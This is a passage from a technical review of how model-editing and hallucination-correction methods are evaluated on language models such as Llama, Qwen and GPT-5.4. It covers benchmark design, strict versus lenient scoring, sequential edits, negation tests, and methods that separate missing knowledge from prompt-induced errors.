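A list of one model's errors can include questions that another model answers correctly. On QAEdit, Llama 2 failed 12,715 questions and Llama 3 failed 10,467. Even if Llama 2 failed every question that Llama 3 did, Llama 3 answered at least 2,248 of Llama 2's failures correctly. If researchers used Llama 2's list to test edits on Llama 3, the pre-edit accuracy would therefore be at least 18%. It would be 69% if the two models' failures overlapped as little as the totals allow.

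One way around this is to use only questions that every model failed, as Yang and colleagues did for a test of 1,000 sequential edits. All the models are then tested on the same questions and start with zero accuracy, but this selection increases the share of faulty questions. If a question's gold answer is false, a model that gives the correct answer will always be marked wrong. Suppose 3% of gold answers are false and each model fails 55% of the sound questions. Faulty questions would make up about 5% of the questions one model failed, but about 16% of those that three models all failed, if the models' mistakes were independent. Real models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so the true increase is probably smaller.

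A new version of the same model needs a new list too, even when the name stays the same, because further training can correct old errors and introduce others. Huang and colleagues link to the specific files they used, so others can repeat their check on the same weights.

Few researchers have built such lists for recent models. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) edits Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Several of the researchers had worked on QAEdit, but their main experiments use random samples from older datasets such as ZsRE and CounterFact. The paper reports the unedited models' general ability, but not how many of the test questions they already answered correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) does report a baseline. The unedited GPT2-XL, from 2019, scored between 19% and 32%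 on three of the study's four datasets. The study also edits Qwen3-1.7B, from 2025, on existing questions.

The same is true of newer work. *DynEdit* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B, and its datasets include two made of counterfactual edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) also relies on existing benchmarks, including one derived from MQuAKE.

The closest thing to a new list comes from programming. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, worked on a specific error, in which a model recommends a software package that does not exist. Attackers can register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. The researchers asked Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeekCoder to recommend packages for a task and sorted the names in each response into valid and hallucinated ones. Each edit case is then

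e = (x, G, H),

where x is the prompt, G is the set of valid packages that this model named and H is the set of hallucinated ones. The edit should make the names in H less likely while keeping those in G. Since both sets come from the model's own response, another model would need new cases.

Package names are much easier to check than most facts, because a public registry lists the valid ones. But the registry has to be the one for the right programming language. When asked for Python packages that work with weather-forecasting tools, Llama-3.1-8B suggested "ecmwfr", which is an R package but not a Python one. The labels can also go out of date, because an invalid name becomes valid when someone registers it.

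For general knowledge, there appears to be no comparable list for any model released in 2026. Building one should not cost much, since the questions are short and the methods are public. Access is a bigger obstacle for the strongest models, because although anyone can collect a closed model's errors by asking it questions, only its developer can edit its weights.

### A checklist for the next dataset

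- Record the exact model version, the prompt and the decoding settings, and save every response in full. If the matching rule turns out to be faulty, researchers can then score the answers again without repeating the experiment.
- Report how many questions the model faced, so that readers can calculate its error rate. HalluEditBench gives only the number of errors.
- Keep some of the questions the model answered correctly, to measure the damage rate.
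- Put a date on every gold answer, and check it against a second source when the model disagrees with it. A check like this would probably have caught the Mary Kom question.
- Accept alternative names and all correct answers, including ones missing from the database. The Fiat question shows that a single recorded answer may not be the only right one.
- Sort responses into right, wrong, abstained and unclear, and put only the wrong ones on the list of hallucinations.
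- Repeat each failed question in other words before accepting it.
- Have people check a random sample of the list and publish the share of mislabelled answers. If they find 10 in a sample of 200, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%.
- Ask all the questions again whenever the model changes, including those the previous version answered correctly, since the new version may fail some of them.

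## Experiments that correct errors and test again

Once researchers have a list of questions that a model gets wrong, they can edit the model and ask the questions again. Huang and colleagues did this with HalluEditBench and Yang and colleagues with QAEdit, using open models of seven or eight billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. In both studies, the editing method FT-M repaired only about 60% of Llama 2's errors, although it had scored near 100% on older datasets. GRACE repaired more errors than any other method in HalluEditBench but only 1.2% of Llama 2's errors in QAEdit. Differences in how the two studies tested the edited models probably explain most of this gap.

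### One edited fact, five measures

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods: FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, ICE and GRACE. The table shows one question for each of the five measures, all from the edit about Trinidad and Tobago's highest point.

| Measure | Example question | Response that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
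| Generalization | What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Portability | In which mountain range is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago located? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital city of Trinidad and Tobago? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Robustness | After a message saying that the answer was wrong: Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Yes |

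Efficacy is the share of originally failed questions that the model answers correctly after the edit. FT-M scored around 60% on both Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, and MEMIT also scored well below its results on older datasets. The usual order, from fewest repairs to most, was FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. ICE's high score is expected because it puts the answer in the prompt.

Generalization is accuracy on questions that test the same fact in another form, such as a rewording, a yes-or-no question or a multiple-choice question. Only ICE raised it by much. GRACE lowered it below the unedited model's score on every type of question. This is unexpected, because GRACE should change the model's answer only when the model's internal state for the prompt is close to a stored key. At a temperature of zero, an unaffected question should get the same answer as before. GRACE must therefore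 have swapped in its stored states on related questions too, and turned some right answers into wrong ones. For example, the edited model might give the mountain's name when the right answer is "Yes".

Portability tests whether the model can use the new fact in a chain of up to six steps. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist to Jakub Pachocki, the model's answer for the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland. ICE raised portability slightly, while the other methods mostly lowered it. The unedited models answered some of the longer questions correctly despite failing the one-step question. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised those answers.

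Another explanation is that a model can answer some of the questions correctly despite its original error, so an edit can't raise the score on them much. Llama3-8B said that "Vincenzo" founded Fiat, and the two-step question asks for the founder's nationality. The correct answer, for Giovanni Agnelli, is Italian, and a model would probably say the same of a Vincenzo. The later questions, on Italy's capital and the Colosseum, follow from that answer. A lower score after the edit is still evidence of damage.

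Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, similarly tested the consequences of edits on GPT-2 models, which date from 2019. They report a gap of up to 24% between scores on the edited facts and on facts that should follow from them. But some of their rules are only tendencies. One assumes that spouses share a citizenship, so an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian is supposed to change her husband's nationality too, although a model that still calls him British has made no logical mistake.

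Locality is the share of answers to other questions about the same subject that stay the same after a correction. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE scored below 40%. FT-M reached about 80% on Mistral, and ICE reached 60% on Llama3-8B. ICE changes no weights and only adds a sentence to the prompt, yet it changed about 40% of Llama3-8B's answers. Some of these changes may be harmless or improvements, because the measure counts any change, including one from a wrong answer to a right one.

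To test robustness, Huang and colleagues told the edited model that its answer was wrong and asked it to confirm the new fact, up to ten times in a row. ICE, GRACE and LoRA did poorly. With ROME and MEMIT, Llama3-8B and Mistral kept confirming the fact at almost the same rate, while on Llama2-7B every method's score dropped sharply. The right answer to these questions is always "Yes", so a model that agrees with every statement would score 100%. Adding questions about the old wrong answer, to which the model should say "No", would show how much of the measured robustness comes from a tendency to agree.

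### The same edits under two scoring rules

Yang and colleagues tested FT-M, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, MEND and WISE. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted change. WISE stores new facts in a side memory, and a router selects which questions use it.

The six methods averaged 38.5% on the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had failed, compared with about 96% in earlier research. FT-M scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. Without WISE and GRACE, the average is 52%.

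The questions might have been harder than those in older datasets, or the scoring might have been stricter. To find out which mattered more, Yang and colleagues scored edits on three datasets under both the usual rules and their own. The rules differ in four ways:

| | Usual editing test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
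| End of the output | At the length of the gold answer | At a full stop, a new line or an end marker |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini marks the whole answer right or wrong |

Averaged over methods and models, scores fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Only QAEdit had been limited to questions the model failed before editing, so most of the fall comes from stricter scoring, not from checking for errors first. The check still matters because it means that FT-M's 61.1% is the share of the model's errors that it corrected.

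Stricter scoring probably explains most of FT-M's drop in HalluEditBench too. On Llama 2's QAEdit failures, FT-M scored 100% under the usual rules and 61.1% under the stricter ones, close to the 60% that Huang and colleagues found for the same model. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two studies used different facts.

### What the gold answer gives away

Teacher forcing can score a whole answer in one run of the model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the program joins the question to the gold answer and has the model predict every answer token at once.

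Suppose an edited model has a 90% chance of predicting each token correctly when all the earlier ones are right. Its average score under teacher forcing is 90% at any answer length. In free generation, it gets a four-token answer completely right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and a ten-token answer about 35% of the time. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure because one wrong token changes the context for every token after it.

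The same problem can affect training. Most methods that edit whole passages into a model train it to predict each token from the correct earlier text. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that this earlier text can make a new fact a likely continuation before the model has learned it. Without the passage, the edited model has trouble recalling the fact, especially if it came late in the passage.

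A test that cuts the output at the gold answer's length doesn't check whether the model stops on its own. If an edit trains a model only on the words of the answer, the model may not learn to stop after them. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below adds one change to the test, on top of the changes in the rows above it.

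| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Free generation | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Output runs to a natural stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Instruction before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

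Letting the output run on has by far the largest effect, lowering FT-M's score by 80 points. Removing teacher forcing matters less, at least when the test repeats the edit's question exactly. It matters more when an instruction comes first, lowering FT-M by 13.7 points and WISE by 24.6. The instruction also helps some edited models stop in time, which is probably why FT-M recovers to 52.8% in the last row.

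The exact figures need some caution because ROME scored 69.1% under the stricter rules on all the questions Llama-3-8b had failed, but 55.6% in this sample. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large with 3,000 questions, so some other setting probably also differed.

Developers of editing methods can fairly object that the stricter test penalizes bad form as well as false statements. The judge rejects even the answer that endlessly repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", although the name is correct. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* points out that evaluation templates often allow 512 tokens for answers that typically have fewer than five, which leaves room for rambling. Yang and colleagues do end the output at the first full stop, but a model that only repeats a name may never write one.

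Some of the extra text, however, is false, like the reply that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The drop from 100% to 20.2% includes both repetition and false additions, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. A study of hallucination should count them separately, because a stopping rule could fix the repetition, while the false additions are new errors.

### Why GRACE came first in one study and last in the other

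GRACE's scores on Llama-3-8b depended heavily on the test. When the question was worded exactly as in the edit and the program cut the output at the gold answer's length, the judge accepted 99.2% of answers. Without the cut-off, it accepted 30.1%. When an instruction came before the question, the judge accepted 0.3% with the cut-off and none without it.

The instruction "Please answer the question" apparently changes the model's internal state enough that it is no longer near the stored key, so the model gives its original wrong answer. ROME is less sensitive to this because it changes a weight matrix that the model uses for every prompt.

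The same edited model scored 0.3% with the judge and 41.2% under teacher forcing. A list of verified errors therefore has a baseline near zero only under the scoring rule that researchers used to find the errors.

Huang and colleagues used the original question for efficacy, which suits GRACE. They do not say where they cut off the output or how they matched answers. They can't have repeated the lenient test unchanged, because FT-M would then have scored close to 100% instead of 60%. Their test was probably stricter than the usual one but still let GRACE recognise the question, perhaps because they used the same instruction during the edit and the test. A matching rule that accepts a right answer followed by extra text would also have helped GRACE. Rerunning their published code with different settings could show whether these explanations are right.

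GRACE worked poorly on reworded questions across the studies. It lowered generalization in HalluEditBench, and under the stricter QAEdit test, Llama 2 edited with GRACE answered only 8.7% of reworded questions correctly.

The QAEdit and HalluEditBench results also seem to conflict on GRACE's side effects. In QAEdit, GRACE left all answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but in HalluEditBench it had the worst locality of any method on Llama2-7B. The choice of questions may explain this. Yang and colleagues picked random questions about other subjects, while Huang and colleagues asked about the subject of the edit, which probably produces an internal state closer to the stored key.

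### A thousand corrections to one model

Each QAEdit score so far comes from a fresh copy of the model with one edit. A company correcting its model would need to make many edits and keep them all. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, and then tested all of them.

Under the stricter rules, the average score fell to 9.3%. Yang and colleagues' results table shows that this average includes FT-M, which scored 40.5%, although they say it excludes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero on all three models.

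FT-M's edits did a lot of damage to the model's answers to unrelated questions. On Llama-3-8b, it repaired 22.9% of the errors but scored 0.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE had a perfect score on unrelated questions but repaired at most 2.2% of the errors.

In a smaller experiment, they used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch initially scored well, but its score fell sharply as later edits overwrote it. Later batches also started with lower scores.

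Editing one fact at a time puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because it was designed to insert many facts together. It did better when Yang and colleagues put all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no combination of method and batch size they tried reached 30% on 1,000 edits. Fine-tuning may also have been tested unfairly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation to unsuitable implementations. It recommends adding each new edit to a growing dataset and fine-tuning on the whole set again, so that the model keeps training on old corrections.

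Newer results support that advice. *KLOD* (2026) reports a free-generation test after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. The model edited with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that uses this approach, gave exactly the target answer to 99.8% of 500 sampled questions, and to 53.0% when they were reworded. Three other results in the same test were 99.6% on the original wording and 48.0% to 61.6% on rewordings. An exact match allows no extra words, so either these models stopped in the right place or the program cut their output there. The edits insert invented facts, so these results are weaker evidence about repairing mistakes.

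### Training the model to use the correction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EtCon* that an edit may put a fact into a model's weights without making the model state it when it writes freely. Their method, also called EtCon, has two stages.

In the first stage, the unedited model writes reasoning about the question, and the program replaces the model's final answer with the correct one. Training on this text then updates a few selected layers. To avoid damaging other abilities, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set ratio.

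The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers to each question, and a program scores them for accuracy, format, brevity and consistency. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This stage trains the model on its own output, which it also has to work from in use.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the edits by letting the models generate text freely and stop on their own, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

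| Dataset and model | Before editing | FT-M | EtCon | EtCon, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEdit, Llama 3 | 12.7% | 34.1% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| QAEdit, Qwen2.5 | 9.8% | 14.6% | 75.1% | 63.0% |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 16.6% | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| ZsRE, Qwen2.5 | 4.4% | 5.6% | 69.4% | 60.8% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 0.6% | 27.9% | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 59.6% | 43.2% |

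These results are much better than the 9.3% in QAEdit's original test of 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues did not limit the questions to known errors, but they report the baseline, so readers can estimate the repair rate. On QAEdit with Llama 3, that rate is about 66% if the edits did not make any correct answers wrong. The low baselines on ZsRE suggest that Llama2-7B's 37.49% in the preliminary study by Huang and colleagues came mostly from partial credit, although the models differ.

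The second stage accounts for most of the improvement. Li and colleagues found that adding it to FT-M raised Llama 3's score on ZsRE from 16.6% to 62.9%, while applying it to the unedited model raised the score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. They conclude that the edit had stored the facts and that the model needed practice in stating them. That may be right, but the second stage also rewards the model for giving the gold answer. An unedited model almost never gives that answer by chance, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The edit may have helped by making the gold answer common enough to reward, and the second stage could then have taught the model much of the fact.

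The kind of errors that remain depends on what the program rewards. Without the reward for clean output, models sometimes gave both the old fact and the new one, and the CounterFact score with Llama 3 fell from 67.1% to 56.1%. Without the reward for consistency, the score fell to 51.6%, often because the model gave the right answer and then retracted it.

EtCon still has weaknesses. Its score on unrelated questions from QAEdit fell from 44.3% to 33.6% with Llama 3, though only from 36.2% to 32.3% with Qwen2.5. With Llama 3, its score on the edited ZsRE questions fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000. On MQuAKE, it correctly answered 54.1% of questions about the edited facts, but only 24.2% of the questions that required two steps. Even so, it is the best evidence among these studies that editing can correct many errors in one model under a realistic test.

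### Asking the edited model what is not true

An edited model can give the right answer for a poor reason, such as linking two names regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by editing models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English, then giving them the negated prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the meaning of the edit should not continue with "English".

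Liu and colleagues tested nine methods that locate a fact and rewrite the weights, including MEMIT, and made 2,000 edits per dataset. On three of four datasets, the edited Llama3-8B-Instruct models completed the negated prompt with the new answer between 52% and 89% of the time. On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, the rate was only 4% to 8%, while the models gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt 65% to 78% of the time. This result is an exception to the researchers' description of a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets.

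They also did the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. On Multi-Counterfact, a version of CounterFact, models answered with the denied fact between 76% and 86% of the time. This is harder to excuse, because the edit had made the model assert the fact it was supposed to deny.

Such mistakes are likely because these methods change the model's internal state at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". A language model reads from left to right, so it computes that state before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edit therefore has the same effect there in both cases, and only later processing can take account of the "not".

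The experiment also needs unedited models as a control, because language models can be bad at negation. An unedited model might also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it does so often, some of the failures come from the model rather than the edit. The main results tables have no row for unedited models, so they don't show how many of the failures the edits caused.

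In another test, the models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. On Multi-Counterfact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged it true only 37.3% of the time. The correct judgment in this test is always "true", so a model that tends to answer "false" would also score badly. The result still shows that an edited model can give an answer and then reject it when asked directly whether it is true.

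Liu and colleagues conclude that the foundations of model editing need rethinking. Their results are a good reason to distrust high scores for this family of methods. They did not test fine-tuning, GRACE, in-context editing or EtCon, which came out later. Negated questions would be easy to add to tests of any of these methods.

### Correcting claims that were never wrong

Apart from GPT-2, the edited models in these experiments have seven or eight billion parameters and are at least two years old. Outside researchers cannot edit the weights of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but they can have a program check its answers and rewrite the false parts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tests such a system on 160 questions about European heart guidelines.

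GPT-5.4 answered each question without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from 2025, split the answer into claims and compared each one with passages retrieved from the guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini flagged a claim as contradicting the passages, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim and the system checked the new version. This process ran for up to three rounds. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four retrieval settings, which gave 1,920 final answers.

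The checker rejected claims 606 times in the first round. Many of these were the same claim in different runs, and grouping them left 160 distinct claims. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 59 were real hallucinations, which a doctor confirmed. Of the rest, 75 agreed with the guidelines, 18 were correct according to another source, and 8 followed a different version of a guideline.

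| Result of rewriting | 59 real hallucinations | 75 correct claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a safer claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system repaired 64% of the real hallucinations but turned 20% of the wrongly rejected claims into errors. Researchers who trusted the checker would have counted all 160 claims as hallucinations, and could have counted harmful rewrites as successful corrections. This is the same mistake as measuring an edit without first showing that the model was wrong, but here some needless corrections also introduced errors. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker still rejected, 17 of them introduced by the correction process.

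Masimov and colleagues say the system cut hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten. They compare 284 hallucinated claims in the first round with 32 final answers that contained a real error. Counting claims both times gives a drop from 284 to 49, closer to a factor of six.

Even that covers only the errors the checker noticed. Without seeing the checker's verdicts, the doctor also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five mistakes. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 across all runs. If those errors stayed in the answers, the system reduced the total from about 736 to about 501, or by roughly a third. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the missed errors allows a reduction of about 19% to 62%. The system still removed many more errors than it introduced.

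Having a second model check each rejection before the claim is rewritten would help. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 rejections, it agreed with 234 of the 284 that involved real hallucinations, but also with 113 of the 235 that involved claims consistent with the guidelines. Rewriting a claim only when both models rejected it would have raised the share of real hallucinations among the rewritten claims from 47% to 61%, but would have left 50 of the 284 hallucinations uncorrected.

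## Asking again: does the model have the right answer?

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact, or only because of how the question was worded. Before editing anything, Huang and colleagues asked their models about each missed fact in other forms, and the models answered some of these questions correctly. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has a settled false belief.

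Whether a model has the right answer affects how to correct its error. If the answer is already in the weights, a different prompt may bring it out, but if it is missing, someone has to supply it. Several research groups have tried to tell the two cases apart by asking a model for the same fact many times. They disagree about how many right answers show that the model knows the fact, and the share of errors they attribute to missing or unreachable knowledge ranges from about a third to more than 90%.

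### Six answers per question

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) introduced a procedure called WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"). They applied it to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using short-answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Each prompt contains three easy questions with their correct answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris", followed by the test question. The model answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A program looks for the gold answer in the first five tokens of each response.

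If the gold answer never appears, WACK labels the question HK−, meaning the model hallucinates because it lacks the knowledge. If it appears all six times, the question counts as high knowledge and goes on to a second stage. WACK leaves out questions with one to five right answers. *HACK*, a follow-up study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), reports that there are few of these. Llama-3.1-8B got 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions right all six times and 30.6% wrong all six times, leaving 3.4% in between.

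In the second stage, the model answers each high-knowledge question again with an altered prompt. If it now answers wrongly, the label is HK+, meaning the model hallucinated despite having the knowledge. For each of the four alterations, the table shows the lowest and highest share of high-knowledge questions that became HK+ across the three models.

| Setting | What comes before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
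|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to answer truthfully and exactly | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story with typos about Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | Three easy questions with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

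The most surprising errors occur in the mildest setting, where the prompt tells the model to be truthful and meticulously accurate. When asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "Polar bear" without this instruction but "Arctic fox" with it.

The top of the overall range of about 4% to 24% comes from the snowballing prompts. A model that reads three false answers and adds a fourth may just be continuing the pattern, so the other settings are a better guide to ordinary use. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues replaced the snowballing prompts with ones closer to what people write, and the rates ranged from 3.7% to 10.6%.

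HK+ errors are also a small part of the total. In the Truthful setting, Llama-3.1-8B made about 840 HK+ errors on TriviaQA, compared with 7,356 HK− questions, so about one in ten of the errors that WACK sorted came on questions the model could answer. On Natural Questions, the share was about one in twenty.

The HK+ label applies to a question paired with a particular prompt. When Simhi and colleagues compared the HK+ questions from two settings in the same model, only 29% to 47% of the combined list appeared in both. Researchers who want to correct such errors therefore have to keep the exact prompt that caused each one.

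### Repairing errors with a sentence

Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair both kinds of error by prefacing the prompt with a sentence that told the model to be completely factual and precise, whatever problems the text contained. They tested 500 random questions of each kind in every setting. The sentence repaired between 9.0% and 51.0% of HK+ errors, but only between 0.8% and 3.2% of HK− errors. It repaired a larger share of HK+ errors in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and setting.

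The comparison supports the distinction, but WACK's selection of questions makes some gap almost certain. The model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times under a slightly different prompt, so almost any change to the failing prompt might bring the right answer back. Results from the Truthful setting suggest that this happened. ChatGPT wrote the ten instructions for that setting as paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", which is nearly the same as the corrective sentence. The model made its errors after being told to be factual, and another instruction to be factual repaired 17% to 34% of them. Testing an irrelevant sentence as a control would show how much of the repair came from the change in wording alone.

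In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used a different kind of evidence. They steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal states to push its output towards true answers. The vector contains no new facts, so they argue that steering can work only when the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. By their argument, some HK− questions must have been mislabelled, unless those corrections were luck.

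The HK− label depends on how the researchers ask the question. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Simhi and colleagues varied the worked examples, the temperature, the number of answers and their length. On average, two versions of the test put 92% to 94% of questions in the same category. Agreement was lowest, about 80%, when they left out the worked examples, as most people do when they ask a chatbot a question.

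### Where the sampling rule came from

WACK adapted its first stage from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers needed to know which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a Google model. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones per prompt. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

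| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column shows the model's accuracy on separate test questions from each category, after training on a natural mixture of all four and stopping at the best point. The categories predict this accuracy well, which is good evidence that they measure something real.

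Gekhman and colleagues count the first three categories as Known, reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. This is doubtful for WeaklyKnown. One question in that category asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and the gold answer is "Journalist". The greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and the sampled ones included "Musician" and "Journalist". A model that lists common occupations will soon produce "Journalist" even if it has no information about McGrew. The 14.1% in the table is also much closer to the result for Unknown facts than for HighlyKnown ones.

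WACK uses far fewer answers but is stricter, since all six must be right. *When to Trust Context* (2025) takes 32 samples and calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85% are right and "maybe known" if at least 30% but less than 85% are. A fact that a model gets right 10 times out of 32 is "maybe known" by this rule and Known by Gekhman and colleagues' definition, but WACK would usually leave it out.

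### Thirty rewordings

Kim and colleagues vary the wording as well as the random draw. They start with the original prompt and build a set of other conditions, each of which combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting. No condition may add a hint. Each question then gets one of four labels:

- **Correct** if the response to the original prompt is right, whatever happens elsewhere.
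- **Semantic illusion** if the first response is wrong but at least one condition gives the right answer (∃c: correct(c) = 1).
- **Expressed uncertainty** if no condition gives the right answer and at least one response expresses doubt (∀c: correct(c) = 0, and ∃c: uncertain(c) = 1).
- **Confabulation** if every response is wrong and none expresses doubt (∀c: correct(c) = 0 and uncertain(c) = 0).

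Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The full grid of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings has 450 combinations. Adding conditions can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer under any condition is enough to make it a semantic illusion. They therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of facts the model cannot reach.

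They recommend about ten paraphrases for everyday use. With that many, the labels agreed with those from all 30 paraphrases at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since a rule that labels guesses as knowledge could be just as consistent.

The shares changed sharply when they added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

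| Label | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Nearly nine tenths of the confabulations were reclassified, almost all of them as expressed uncertainty. But one "I don't know" anywhere in the grid is enough to reclassify a question, so the figures don't measure how often these models would express uncertainty to a user who asks once. Kim and colleagues also assembled the questions as a controlled test set, so the shares are not estimates for ordinary use.

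They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original prompts. Seven of these rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Without the invitation to abstain, these seven corrected on average 3.9% of the confabulations they detected and 29.5% of the semantic illusions.

A sceptic could object that confabulations resist correction by definition, because the label requires the model to fail every time. Kim and colleagues reply that the correction methods were not given the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't use paraphrasing. This answers only part of the objection, because a question that a model sometimes gets right is more likely both to be labelled a "semantic illusion" and to be answered correctly on any further attempt. Without any correction, Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly for 17% of the paraphrases,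 and Llama for 13%. If the averages are similar to these medians, rephrasing the question would alone account for about half of the 29.5%.

### One question, two labels

The two schemes can disagree about whether a model knows who OpenAI's chief scientist is. Take the invented model from the start, which gives "Ilya" a probability of 0.6 and "Jakub" 0.3, so its greedy answer is wrong. At WACK's temperature of 0.5, "Jakub" has a probability of about 0.2, so the chance that all five sampled answers miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. WACK would therefore label the question HK−, meaning the model lacks the fact, a third of the time and leave it out otherwise. Kim and colleagues need only one "Jakub Pachocki" from hundreds of responses to count the model as having the fact, so they would almost certainly call the error a semantic illusion.

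Other patterns of answers to this question would produce these labels:

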